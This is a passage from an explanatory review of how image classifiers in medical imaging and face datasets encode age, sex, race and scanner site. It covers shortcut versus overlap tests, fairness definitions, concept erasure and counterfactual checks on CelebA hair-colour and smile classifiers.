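Separating the effects of the patient from those of the equipment is just as hard in brain scans. *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts* (Souza, Wilms and colleagues, 2023) used 1,880 MRI scans from 41 sites, originally collected for research on Parkinson's disease. A network identified the site with 85% accuracy. The accuracy did not change when the researchers matched every scan's distribution of brightness to that of a reference scan, a common way of making sites comparable.

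The researchers then replaced each scan with a map of how much every part of the brain had to stretch or shrink to fit a standard brain. These maps mainly show the brain's shape, yet the network still identified the site 54% of the time. When they randomly assigned the scans to ten made-up sites, accuracy fell to the 10% expected from guessing.

Scanner type and disease status contributed significantly to site recognition, and so did age when the network had only the shape maps. A network can therefore recognise a site partly by the people scanned there. Errors in fitting brains to the standard shape may also have helped the network recognise sites, since the regions that mattered most are hard to align.

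Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, tried to separate the two sources directly. They used one model to produce images that kept the brain's structure but suppressed differences in contrast between scanners, and another to summarise the contrast. They then predicted each attribute from the original scan, the structure and the contrast. The results for three datasets combined were:

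| Attribute | Original scan | Structure | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, balanced accuracy | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Race (Black or White), balanced accuracy | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Age, average error in years | 3.91 | 4.35 | 5.21 |

Structure preserved nearly all the information about sex and race. Contrast carried less, and it was often useless in a different dataset. A race classifier trained on the OASIS dataset and tested on another, HCP, had a balanced accuracy of 0.87 with structure and 0.50 with contrast. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies in each class, so guessing scores 0.50 here.

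The separation was incomplete. The structural images still predicted with 42.5% accuracy which of 15 groups of scanners and settings had produced a scan, compared with 6.7% for guessing. The contrast summaries also predicted the volume inside the skull. This was probably largely due to differences between the people scanned at each site, because the scanner settings alone predicted the volume nearly as well. Still, the brain results point towards anatomy more strongly than the X-ray results do, so the source of a demographic signal may differ between types of image.

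Tissue slides can also carry information about race through the site that prepared them. *Drop the shortcuts* (Wang, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) cites a breast-cancer model that reflected ethnicity through the staining of slides at one institution, which had more Black patients than the others. The staining came from the laboratory and was linked to ethnicity through where patients received care.

### What it means to predict self-reported race

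In these studies, race is the category a patient reported and a hospital recorded. Gichoya and colleagues define it as "a social, political, and legal construct", shaped by how other people see someone and how that person identifies. They note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. Duffy and colleagues add that the categories have no objective definition and have varied over time and between places. CheXpert lists race as unknown for 28% of its patients, and Gichoya and colleagues left out Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded them differently.

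A social category such as race can leave physical traces. Living conditions and access to care affect which illnesses people develop, how early doctors find them and which machine takes the image. In the Cedars-Sinai records, chronic kidney disease appeared in 41% of the entries for Black patients and 25% of those for White patients. Duffy and colleagues see such gaps as a sign of structural racism. Ancestry may also contribute, since it is correlated with self-reported race, though the two are not the same.

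A high AUC therefore means that images from people in these categories differ on average in ways a network can use. It doesn't identify the cause or show that race is a biological division of humanity. A network might recognise coal miners from the dust in their lungs, even though mining isn't an inherited trait. The predictions also depend on the labels, so a classifier trained on the racial categories used in American hospitals can't be expected to reproduce those of a country that defines race differently.

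### Encoding in foundation models

Foundation models also encode demographic information in their features. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, examined three models on retinal photographs and three on chest X-rays, and all six encoded age and sex. On the X-rays, the AUC for sex was 0.99. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) reports that models trained to match images with text encode both attributes, even though plots of their features show no obvious separation between groups. A developer who looked only at the plots could wrongly conclude that the information was absent.

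Finding that a network encodes a patient's age, sex or race doesn't show that it relies on them for diagnosis, partly because networks can encode these attributes without learning to diagnose anything. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested six models on 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. A simple classifier could distinguish Black from White patients using the features of any of the six, with AUCs from 0.71 to 0.90. Four of the models had learned only from general image collections, not medical ones, so they can't have come to encode race by using it as a shortcut to disease.

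A network trained for diagnosis may keep only part of the information in an image. Sutariya and Petersen trained one on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, froze its features and tried to predict patients' race from them. The AUC was 0.64, far below the scores of networks trained to recognise race. The comparison is rough, because Sutariya and Petersen used fewer images, included Hispanic patients and gave every racial group the same number of positive cases of each finding in the test set.

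*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) tested whether patients whose demographics were easier to read were also easier to identify as members of the training set. People link this risk to demographic encoding, but on CheXpert all 72 associations tested were statistically equivalent to zero.

Kim and colleagues tested whether classifiers relied on an attribute by removing the part of the features from which a linear model could predict it, then retraining a simple classifier for each of ten findings. Sex was the easiest attribute to predict, with an average AUC of 0.94, but removing it lowered diagnostic AUC by less than 0.001. Race had an average AUC of 0.83, and removing it lowered diagnostic AUC by 0.0015. More flexible networks could still predict both attributes afterwards, so the test covers only simple, linear use. Heart failure was harder to predict than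 either, at 0.77, yet removing it lowered diagnostic AUC by 0.018, the largest drop among 24 attributes.

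## When diagnoses depend on demographics: confounding or biology

Diagnostic AUC fell when Kim and colleagues removed information about heart failure from the features of chest X-ray models, but the reason is unclear. Heart failure enlarges the heart and causes fluid to collect in and around the lungs, which are among the findings the classifiers had to detect. Removing that information may also have removed some of the evidence for these findings.

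Age raises the same difficulty. Glaucoma becomes much more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing change the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. If a classifier gets worse at detecting glaucoma after researchers remove age from its features, it may have been labelling older-looking eyes as glaucomatous because most glaucoma patients in the training data were old. Sharma calls this a shortcut. Alternatively, the signs of glaucoma may resemble the signs of ageing, so that removing age information also removes some of the information about glaucoma. Sharma calls this an overlap.

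A classifier can be right to use age as a clue. An older person with an ambiguous scan is more likely to have glaucoma than a younger person with a similar scan, and a doctor would take that into account. But the training data may exaggerate the link, so the classifier may wrongly diagnose glaucoma in a healthy older patient.

### Should a diagnosis depend on age, sex or race?

One position is that a diagnostic model should be invariant to demographic attributes, meaning that its features or predictions should not vary with a patient's age, sex or race. Otherwise, two patients with the same signs of disease might get different diagnoses. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, note that shortcuts are likely to harm atypical patients most, such as a man with breast cancer or a dark-skinned person with melanoma. The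 link between a demographic attribute and a disease may also be weaker at another hospital. Brown and colleagues accept that age can be a legitimate clue, but regard race as a social category and consider any use of it likely to be a shortcut.

The opposing position is that a model should keep attributes that affect the disease, because discarding them makes diagnoses worse. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, set out the mathematical case. Strict invariance requires the learned features z to have the same distribution in every group a:

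$$p(z \mid a) = p(z)$$

Since the prediction depends only on the features, the model must then flag the same share of each group as diseased. Suppose that 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have the disease. A perfect classifier would flag exactly those shares, so it would violate the requirement. If the model instead flags 20% of each group, it misses at least a third of the sick older patients, and at least half of the younger patients it flags are healthy. Whatever share it flags, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points, the difference in prevalence.

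A weaker requirement compares only patients with the same diagnosis y:

$$p(z \mid y, a) = p(z \mid y)$$

This allows the model to flag more of the older patients, but it conflicts with calibration. If a score is four times as common among sick patients as among healthy ones in both age groups, and the disease rates are the same as before, then 63% of older patients with that score have the disease, compared with 31% of younger ones, so no single probability is correct for both groups.

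Both requirements also ignore differences within a diagnosis. If one group tends to see a doctor later, its patients will have more advanced disease. The model can then give the two groups the same distribution of features only by treating a mild case in one like a severe case in the other, so similar patients from different groups can be treated differently.

Another proposal is that changing only the attribute should leave the prediction unchanged. Petersen and colleagues doubt that anyone can define "only" for a medical image. Turning a woman's chest X-ray into a man's might mean changing the shape of the torso, the breast tissue, the size of the organs and the way the disease looks. If all of these change, the proposal amounts to the weaker requirement above and has the same drawbacks, and otherwise someone has to decide which of them should change.

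Petersen and colleagues conclude that encoding an attribute is not in itself unfair. In the best case, a model could learn only the aspects of sex or ancestry that matter for the task, on a continuous scale, without sorting people into social categories. They still see a use for methods that merely discourage unnecessarily strong encoding.

The choice depends partly on why the attribute and the disease are linked. Dombrowski and colleagues expect a trade-off between accuracy and fairness when the two are truly dependent, but little benefit from using the attribute when they are not. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, suggest that a model should rely on an attribute exactly as much as the attribute affects the disease. This is sensible, but developers rarely know how large that effect is. Race may affect disease through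 poverty, for example, and the strength of that connection varies by place and over time. Yang and colleagues would leave the decision to whoever deploys the model.

### Unequal error rates do not prove reliance

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, asked whether race or sex influenced a network's diagnoses. They trained networks on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, using about 43,000 patients from each, and focused on two labels, pleural effusion and "no finding". For each label, they chose one threshold for all patients to give an overall false-positive rate of 20%.

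A false positive for "no finding" means the network clears a patient who has something wrong. On MIMIC-CXR, this happened to 25% of Black patients with a finding and 19% of White patients with one. Yet the AUC was 0.85 in both groups, so the network ranked patients equally well within each.

The Black patients in the test set were also younger on average and more often had nothing wrong. To allow for this, the researchers resampled the test images so that the racial groups had equal size, similar ages and similar disease rates. After resampling, the two error rates were 21% and 20%. But the difference for effusion remained. On the resampled CheXpert images, the network found 72% of effusions in Black patients, 78% in White patients and 80% in Asian patients.

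Glocker and colleagues also tested each network on the other collection and found similar disparities. They took this as a sign that the make-up of the test sets was responsible, but networks trained on either collection could have learned the same bias, because Black patients had fewer effusions and more "no finding" labels than White patients in both.

The disease network's features could be used to predict race, with an AUC of 0.78 for Black patients on CheXpert, but features from a network trained only on ordinary photographs gave the same result, and those from a network with random weights still reached 0.67. Glocker and colleagues therefore looked at how the features were arranged. In plots of the disease network's features, younger patients clustered with the "no finding" cases, while race and sex showed no obvious pattern. When they trained a network to predict disease, race and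 sex together, the features that best separated disease were largely unrelated to those for race and sex. They found no strong evidence that the disease network used race, but weak use would be hard to see in a plot, and they found a link between race and the network's outputs in some statistical tests.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), a comparison of 117 chest X-ray models, supports the distinction between ranking and thresholds. No model had a significant racial difference in AUC within either of the two hospitals that recorded race, but 40 did when all test patients were pooled, so pooling hospitals can create an apparent racial difference in ranking. By contrast, AUC differed significantly by age within hospitals in 64 models, and false-positive rates did in 116, so moving the threshold alone would not make these models work equally well at all ages.

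Kim and colleagues' experiment also showed that stopping a model from relying on certain features did little to make its results more equal across groups. Removing race from the features barely changed the average difference in AUC between the best-served and worst-served racial groups, which fell from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and age together lowered overall AUC by 0.026 without narrowing the differences between sexes or age groups.

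The strength of an attribute's association with the finding in the data best predicted how much AUC fell when the attribute was removed. It explained about half of the variation across 24 attributes, ten findings and six models. For attributes with two values, how well the features encoded the attribute explained less than one additional percentage point. The models encoded both age and sex strongly, but age was more closely linked to the findings, and removing it lowered AUC by 0.012, compared with less than 0.001 for sex.

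### Changing how much a network encodes

Brown and colleagues developed a more direct test, called shortcut testing. If a network uses age as a shortcut, changing how much information about age its features encode should also change how evenly it performs across ages. Changing the encoding should have no systematic effect on that evenness if the network encodes age only incidentally.

The researchers trained networks on ChestX-ray14 to detect effusion and predict age from the same features. During training, the age task sends corrections back to these shared features. Multiplying the corrections by a positive number makes the features encode age more strongly, while multiplying by a negative number makes them encode it less. Using 25 multipliers and five random starts for each produced 125 networks per dataset. The researchers then froze each network and measured the error of its age estimates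 in years. A network trained only to predict age was off by 6.4 years, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the average age.

They measured fairness by estimating how quickly the detection rate and the false-alarm rate changed with age. A value of 0 means no steady trend, and 0.01 corresponds to a change of about 10.5% per decade.

They repeated the experiment on three versions of the training data. A negative correlation in the last column means that networks that encoded less information about age performed more evenly, which indicates a shortcut.

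| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | Average AUC | Correlation between age error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 |
| Age gap enlarged | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 |
| Ages balanced | about 0 | 0.883 | 0.12, not significant |

The highest AUC came from the data that produced the strongest shortcut. How well a network encoded age did not reveal whether it used the shortcut. Among networks whose age estimates were off by 8.5 to 9.5 years, those trained on balanced data differed in performance by an average of 1.6% per decade of age, and those trained on the data with the enlarged gap by 47%. Only the second group had been able to use age to predict effusion.

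Brown and colleagues define a shortcut differently from Sharma. They call an attribute's influence a shortcut if it makes performance less equal across groups without considerably improving accuracy, and they let the user decide what counts as considerable. Detecting an enlarged heart on CheXpert was an easy case to judge. Networks that encoded race more strongly were less fair between Black and White patients, and some fairer networks were just as accurate, so using race had no benefit.

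The results for acne were harder to interpret. In a collection of skin photographs, the acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the network encoded age and performed unevenly across ages. Reducing the encoding had no significant effect on fairness, so Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. Acne may look different in older people, for example, or the training data may have included too few older patients with it. But the correlation was −0.18, not far from the −0.22 that they counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data. Their method tests whether a shortcut is present and does not measure its size, so the acne result is best treated as undecided.

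### Corrected models at new hospitals

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering four diagnostic labels, four demographic attributes and six training methods. They compared underdiagnosis rates between groups, meaning how often a model missed a disease or wrongly predicted no finding. The rates differed by as much as 30 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults.

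Yang and colleagues found that models that encoded an attribute more strongly also tended to have larger differences between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax. They compared models trained on the same data, where the link between the attribute and the label was fixed. Brown and colleagues found no relationship between encoding and fairness when they compared training sets in which that link varied. The two results are consistent if encoding an attribute does harm only when the training data link it to the label.

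Several training methods corrected the differences on new images from the same hospital. For an enlarged heart, ordinary models had miss rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Methods that gave more weight to groups with worse results, or removed information about the attribute from the features, closed this gap at a similar AUC. But for "no finding", models with more equal error rates tended to have less equal calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 for age, as Petersen and colleagues would have predicted.

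The corrections did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the models on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUC on the original data usually had a higher AUC on the new data too, but the fairest models on the original data were not always the fairest on the new data. In five of 16 combinations of label and attribute, models that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair on the new data. One reason is that a change of hospital can affect groups unequally. A "no finding" model trained on CheXpert was equally accurate for sick men and sick women in that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, the share of sick patients it wrongly cleared rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 points for men.

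A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing data from a new hospital. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing among models with an AUC close to the best. Choosing the model that encoded the demographic attribute least led to smaller differences between groups than choosing the one that was fairest on data from the training source, averaged over 42 combinations of external dataset, label and attribute. Among the training methods, the one that removed the attribute from the features did best.

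This is the best evidence here for invariance, though it concerns models that encode less of an attribute rather than none. It also concerns equal miss rates across groups, which a model can achieve without giving patients accurate probabilities. The external evidence on race comes only from CheXpert, because the other four datasets did not record race.

### Erasing age and sex from matched patients

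None of these studies separates a shortcut from an overlap. Sharma's test is meant to do so by combining matching with concept erasure, the method Kim and colleagues used, which removes an attribute from a model's features and retrains a classifier. The drop in AUC measures how much the erasure reduces the classifier's performance.

A foundation model's features for an image can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. The age direction in that space runs from the average point for patients under 60 to the average for those aged 60 or over. Sharma found the sex direction in the same way, adjusted the two to be perpendicular, and scaled them to length 1. For features x and directions d<sub>age</sub> and d<sub>sex</sub>, the erased features are

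$$\tilde{x} = x - (x \cdot d_{\text{age}})\,d_{\text{age}} - (x \cdot d_{\text{sex}})\,d_{\text{sex}}$$

The test then has four steps:

1. Erase both directions from the features of all patients, retrain a simple disease classifier and record the cost.
2. Pair each diseased patient with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age differs by no more than two years.
3. Retrain the classifier on these pairs alone, erase again and record the new cost.
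4. Shuffle the ages and sexes among the paired patients, erase the meaningless directions that result, and subtract their average cost from the cost in step 3.

Within the pairs, age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis. If the model was only using them as a shortcut, erasing them should lower its performance no more than erasing the shuffled directions does. If signs of the disease overlap with signs of age or sex, erasing them should still lower it more. The shuffled control is necessary because removing any two directions can discard useful information. In an early layer of one X-ray model, erasing age and sex lowered the AUC for an enlarged heart by 0.023 among age-matched patients, but erasing the shuffled directions lowered it by 0.024, so the drop is not evidence of an overlap.

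Sharma repeated the matching 20 times because a single set of pairs might be unusual. Each row of the table gives the range of average results across three foundation models. The last two columns show the performance loss beyond that of the shuffled control.

| Disease and dataset | Cost, all patients | Extra cost, matched on age | Extra cost, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | 0.032–0.090 | none | not tested |
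| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | 0.008–0.022 | 0–0.008 | under 0.001 |
| Enlarged heart, ChestX-ray14 | 0.016–0.026 | 0.002–0.008 | under 0.001 |
| Effusion, ChestX-ray14 | 0.013–0.022 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

PAPILA contains 420 retinal photographs, in which the healthy people are younger than the patients. Glaucoma affected 6–7% of the eyes of people under 60 and 42–47% of the eyes of people aged 70 or over. Erasing age and sex information greatly reduced the classifiers' performance, but caused no detectable drop on 79 age-matched pairs. The classifiers still reached an AUC of 0.72 to 0.80 on the matched eyes, so they had also learned signs of glaucoma itself.

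An ophthalmologist examined some of the healthy PAPILA eyes without knowing each eye's glaucoma score or the person's age. The ten highest-scoring eyes belonged to people who were on average 15 years older than the people with the lowest-scoring eyes. The central hollow of the optic disc, which glaucoma enlarges, was about the same size in both groups. The high-scoring photographs were also of poorer quality, so age may not have been the only influence on the scores.

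Sharma concludes that a shortcut best explains all the performance drops in the table. A shortcut here includes any use of the link between age and diagnosis, even where the link is real. The test can show that a classifier used age, but not whether it should have. Using age would help to rank patients at a clinic where glaucoma rises with age as steeply as in PAPILA, but it would produce too many false alarms among older patients at a clinic where the link is weaker.

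Cataract shows that the size of an effect is more informative than whether it is labeled a shortcut. Age and sex alone predicted cataract in ODIR-5K with an AUC of 0.73, but the models scored about 0.97 on all eyes and 0.96 on age-matched ones. Sharma describes cataract as a disease without a shortcut. However, erasing age and sex information lowered the AUC on all eyes by about 0.01, and this drop also disappeared after matching. By the rule applied to glaucoma, that is a shortcut, although a very small one.

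### Why matching on age alone misled

For an enlarged heart, matching on age alone left an extra performance loss of 0.002 to 0.008, which appeared in at least 18 of the 20 matchings for every model. A researcher who stopped there would have concluded that the model has difficulty distinguishing an enlarged heart from an ageing chest.

The remaining drop in AUC came from sex. Pairs matched on age could still consist of a man and a woman, so sex could help predict which of them was ill. The X-ray features encoded sex almost perfectly, so every model could use it. The test erases sex as well as age, which removed this information and lowered the AUC. When Sharma also matched on sex, this drop disappeared, although the number of pairs barely changed, from 1,496 to 1,494.

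The same mistake could occur with attributes on which Sharma did not match patients, such as hospital or machine. If either is linked to both age and disease, it could affect the performance losses measured on all patients, and matching on age and sex would not fully remove its influence.

### Testing the test

A test that finds no overlap is useful only if it can detect overlap when it exists. Sharma checked this by using real features to build cases with known answers.

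In one check, Sharma kept all 316 eyes with glaucoma in ODIR-5K but replaced the random healthy eyes with ones from younger people, which widened the average age gap from 5.3 to 9.3 years. For RETFound, a foundation model trained on retinal photographs, the performance loss from erasure on all patients nearly doubled, from 0.030 to 0.058. The extra loss after age matching changed little, from 0.006 to 0.005, so the added confounding did not distort the age-matched test, as intended.

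In another experiment, Sharma created an overlap between disease and age by shifting the features of diseased patients along the age direction, as if the disease made patients look older. On chest X-rays, a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation produced an extra performance drop of 0.010, and half a standard deviation produced 0.024. On retinal photographs, the larger shift produced an extra drop of only 0.007, even though erasure on all patients reduced performance by 0.125. The classifier had recovered much of the erased information from correlated features.

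That recovery seriously limits the test. Sharma also planted an overlap by making the diagnosis depend on a patient's position along the age direction, and the test did not detect it. The test can find an overlap that lies mainly along the erased directions, but may miss one spread over many related features. The overlap in real diseases could well be spread out in this way.

Sharma also checked for false alarms, using artificial diagnoses that depended on true age but involved no overlap. With one of the two retinal models, the test wrongly detected an overlap in three of six such cases, with an extra loss of up to 0.005 AUC. Sharma therefore treats 0.005 AUC as the smallest difference the test can detect. The extra losses after matching on both age and sex were all well below that, so they do not rule out a small overlap.

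The 0.005 figure is probably too optimistic for PAPILA, because it comes from ODIR-5K, which had 316 pairs. PAPILA had only 79, and the measured drops in performance at other layers of the models were uncertain by roughly 0.01 to 0.04 either way. There were also too few pairs to match on sex. The large drop across all PAPILA patients is good evidence that the classifiers used age, but the absence of a drop after matching doesn't rule out a modest overlap.

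### Further training and hidden age

Developers often fine-tune a foundation model, meaning they continue training some of its layers on their own task. Sharma fine-tuned the last four of RETFound's 24 blocks of layers, using three random starts for each dataset.

On PAPILA, the model became more dependent on age, but this did not show in its ordinary test AUC, which barely changed, from 0.826 to between 0.827 and 0.837. Among healthy eyes, the correlation between age and the glaucoma score rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. The difference in AUC between all eyes and age-matched eyes more than doubled, from 0.042 to about 0.10.

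On ODIR-5K, fine-tuning raised AUC from 0.827 to about 0.91, and the gain held on age-matched eyes. ODIR-5K is 16 times as large and has a weaker link between age and glaucoma. The experiment can't show which of these differences protected the model.

Erasure may not solve the problem, because it can hide an attribute from simple classifiers but not from more complex ones. In Kim and colleagues' test, a small neural network could still tell whether a patient was 60 or over. With RETFound's features on ODIR-5K, its AUC was 0.722 before erasure and 0.715 afterwards. If a developer passed the erased features to such a network, its diagnoses could still depend on age.

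## Hair colour, smiles and gender in face images

Age and disease can alter the same tissue in an X-ray, so it is hard to tell whether a classifier is using age as a shortcut or detecting changes that age and disease share. Hair colour and gender are easier to separate because anyone can see whether a man in a photograph is blond. Researchers have therefore used celebrity photographs to measure how much classifiers rely on gender and to develop tests for that reliance.

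### Blond men in CelebA

CelebA contains 202,599 celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "Blond Hair", "Smiling" and "Male". Many of the labels are strongly correlated. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that 99.96% of the training faces with a moustache are men. According to *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019), women make up 94% of the people with blond hair, 65% of those smiling and 48% of those with black hair. Gender is also easy to recognise. The networks in *Attention IoU* (2025) predicted it more accurately than any other label except eyeglasses.

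"Gender" here means the label that annotators chose from a person's appearance. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) object that the label treats gender as binary and visually obvious, and that celebrities show a narrow range of gender expression. They also note that hair colour varies continuously, so the line between blond and non-blond depends on the annotators.

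The usual task is to classify hair as blond or not, with gender as the confounder. *ExMap* (2024) gives the size of each group:

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

Most of the women are not blond, so a classifier can't do this task from gender alone. The correlation between gender and blond hair is only 0.31, compared with 0.90 between age and disease in the invented brain scans. Gender is still informative, because the odds of being blond are about 15 times as high for a woman as for a man. If a woman's hair is ambiguous enough to give her a 50% chance of the blond label, a man with the same hair has a chance of about 6%, assuming the hair is equally strong evidence of being blond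 for both genders.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 on this task in the ordinary way. It classified 94.8% of the test images correctly, but only 41.1% of the blond men. Its accuracy on the other three groups combined was about 95%.

After one pass through the training set, accuracy on new images of blond men was 25.0%. After 50 passes it was only 41.1%, although the network correctly classified at least 99.9% of the blond men in the training set. It had evidently memorised many of them without learning a rule that worked on new images. Choosing the training settings that gave the highest worst-group accuracy raised accuracy on new images of blond men to 47.8%. In *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility* (2021), a smaller network trained on 40% of the data had an accuracy of 37% in its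 worst group and 99% in its best.

A network may have poor accuracy on blond men for reasons other than relying on gender. It may have been trained on too few of them. Their hair might also be shorter and harder to judge, or their labels less consistent, but these two explanations can't account for most of the failure. Sagawa and colleagues reached 88.9% accuracy in the worst group with the same photographs by training for performance on that group. A more direct test of whether the network relies on gender is to find which changes to a face alter its prediction.

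### Changing a face until the answer flips

Making a counterfactual image requires a generative model, a network that has learned to produce realistic pictures from a list of numbers called a code. Similar codes produce similar faces, so a small change to the code might lengthen the hair or turn the head. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, used such a model to test hair-colour classifiers:

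1. An encoder converts a photograph into a code from which the generator can approximately reproduce it.
2. The classifier labels the generated face.
3. An algorithm adjusts the code slightly, so that the classifier moves towards the other hair colour while the face stays close to the original.
4. The algorithm repeats this adjustment until the classifier's answer flips.

For a photograph x, a generator G, a classifier f and a desired answer y′, the algorithm looks for the code z that minimises

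$$L(x, G(z)) + \lambda\,\ell(f(G(z)), y')$$

The first term measures the difference from the original picture, and the second measures how far the classifier's output is from the desired answer. The number λ sets the balance between them.

The generator limits the search to plausible faces. Without it, an algorithm could often flip the classifier's answer by altering pixels in ways no person would notice, which would reveal little about hair or gender.

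A second classifier then checks the gender of the counterfactual face. If g is this checking classifier, a<sub>i</sub> the gender in photograph i and x̃<sub>i</sub> its counterfactual, the confounding metric is the share of the n counterfactuals in which gender changed:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[g(\tilde{x}_i) \ne a_i]$$

The bold 1 equals one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. Making a man look like a woman helps the algorithm move a hair-colour classifier's answer towards "blond" if the classifier uses gender as a clue, but not if it ignores gender.

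The checking classifier must not itself rely on hair colour to predict gender. Joshi and colleagues trained one that misclassified 1.8% of blond men as women, but only 0.2% of black-haired men. They adjusted it until its error rates were the same for both hair colours, which lowered its accuracy on black-haired people from 99.7% to 98.9%.

### Two hair-colour classifiers

Joshi and colleagues trained two networks to distinguish black from blond hair. They trained the first on all the black-haired and blond people in the training data, and the second on only the black-haired men and blond women, so gender perfectly predicted the second network's training labels. They evaluated both on the same mixed set of faces.

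| | Trained on all black-haired and blond faces | Trained on black-haired men and blond women |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.3% | 91.6% |
| Counterfactuals that changed gender, all faces | 17.0% | 43.2% |
| Black-haired men | 45.5% | 77.2% |
| Black-haired women | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Blond men | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Blond women | 4.8% | 50.2% |

The metric rose sharply only for black-haired men and blond women, as expected if the second classifier relied on gender. Making a blond woman look like a man helps move that classifier towards "black hair", whereas making a blond man look like a woman would move it towards "blond".

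The second classifier must have learned a good deal about hair colour, although its training data never required it to. Its accuracy was 91.6%. The results imply that about 52% of the black-haired people and 6% of the blond people were men, so a classifier using gender alone would have scored only about 68%. Joshi and colleagues also noticed that the second classifier's counterfactuals changed the background more than the hair.

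The first classifier is harder to interpret. It was almost always right, yet 45.5% of the black-haired men became women when their images were changed to blond. The classifier may have relied partly on gender, since nearly all the blond people in its training data were women too, but the generator may also have had trouble producing a blond man. The metric can't distinguish between these explanations. The increase from 17% to 43% is better evidence than either figure alone because both classifiers were tested with the same generator and differed only in their training data.

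### Smile classifiers trained on skewed data

In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019) developed a method that produces a series of faces instead of a single counterfactual. A user can raise or lower the classifier's probability of "smiling" in steps and watch the face change. They trained the generator to produce realistic faces that change the classifier's output by the requested amount, and to return the original face when no change is requested or a change is reversed.

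Earlier work proposed testing counterfactual explanation methods on a classifier with a known bias. In *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with three methods: progressive exaggeration, an improved version of xGEMs called xGEM+, and their own method, DiVE. They trained one smile classifier on data in which the men smiled and the women did not, and another on data without this bias. They used a separate network to check the gender of the counterfactual faces.

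The table shows the share of counterfactuals that changed gender. The last column gives an estimate of each classifier's actual bias, based on how much its accuracy differed between men and women.

| Classifier and direction of change | Progressive exaggeration | xGEM+ | DiVE | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, towards smiling | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Biased, towards not smiling | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
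| Unbiased, towards smiling | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Unbiased, towards not smiling | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

All three methods gave higher scores for the biased classifier, so the metric detects the bias. Singla and colleagues preferred methods that gave a higher score for the biased classifier and a lower one for the unbiased classifier. Rodríguez and colleagues object that this assumes the biased classifier always predicts smiling from gender. A network trained on skewed data may learn only part of the link, as the second hair-colour classifier did, in which case a very high score would exaggerate its bias. They therefore prefer the method whose score is closest to the accuracy gap.

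This is an improvement because the accuracy gap comes from real photographs and does not depend on a generator. But the accuracy gap and the confounding metric measure different things. A classifier that adds up evidence from the mouth and from gender could be far more accurate for smiling men than for smiling women, and an algorithm could still flip every answer by changing only the mouth. The accuracy gap would then be large and the confounding metric zero. The two are guaranteed to agree only when a classifier uses nothing but gender.

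The easiest way to change a smile classifier's answer is often to add or remove a smile, which may be why all the scores for the biased classifier fell so far below the accuracy gap. Rodríguez and colleagues call counterfactuals of this kind trivial, because they show only that the classifier responds to what it should detect. In a test with a classifier for "young", only 5% of the counterfactuals from progressive exaggeration were non-trivial, compared with 51% for the best version of DiVE. That version divides the code into parts and changes one part at a time, so the algorithm can't always make the easiest change. A low score on the metric is therefore weak evidence that a classifier ignores gender.

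### When the generator and the checker share the bias

Like a classifier, a generator learns from its training pictures which traits go together. *Using latent space regression to analyze and leverage compositionality in GANs* (2021) found that men smiled less often than women in a high-resolution version of CelebA, and that faces from a generator trained on it had the same imbalance. If a generator has rarely seen a trait in men, adding that trait to a man's face may also make the face more feminine, regardless of the classifier.

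*Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* (2022) tested a classifier that distinguishes men from women. The counterfactuals that moved it most strongly towards "woman" had long blond hair. When the method used eyeglasses to turn the actor Viggo Mortensen into a woman, it also gave him blond hair and an open smile. The study attributes such changes to biases in the training data. These biases could have entered through the classifier, the generator or both.

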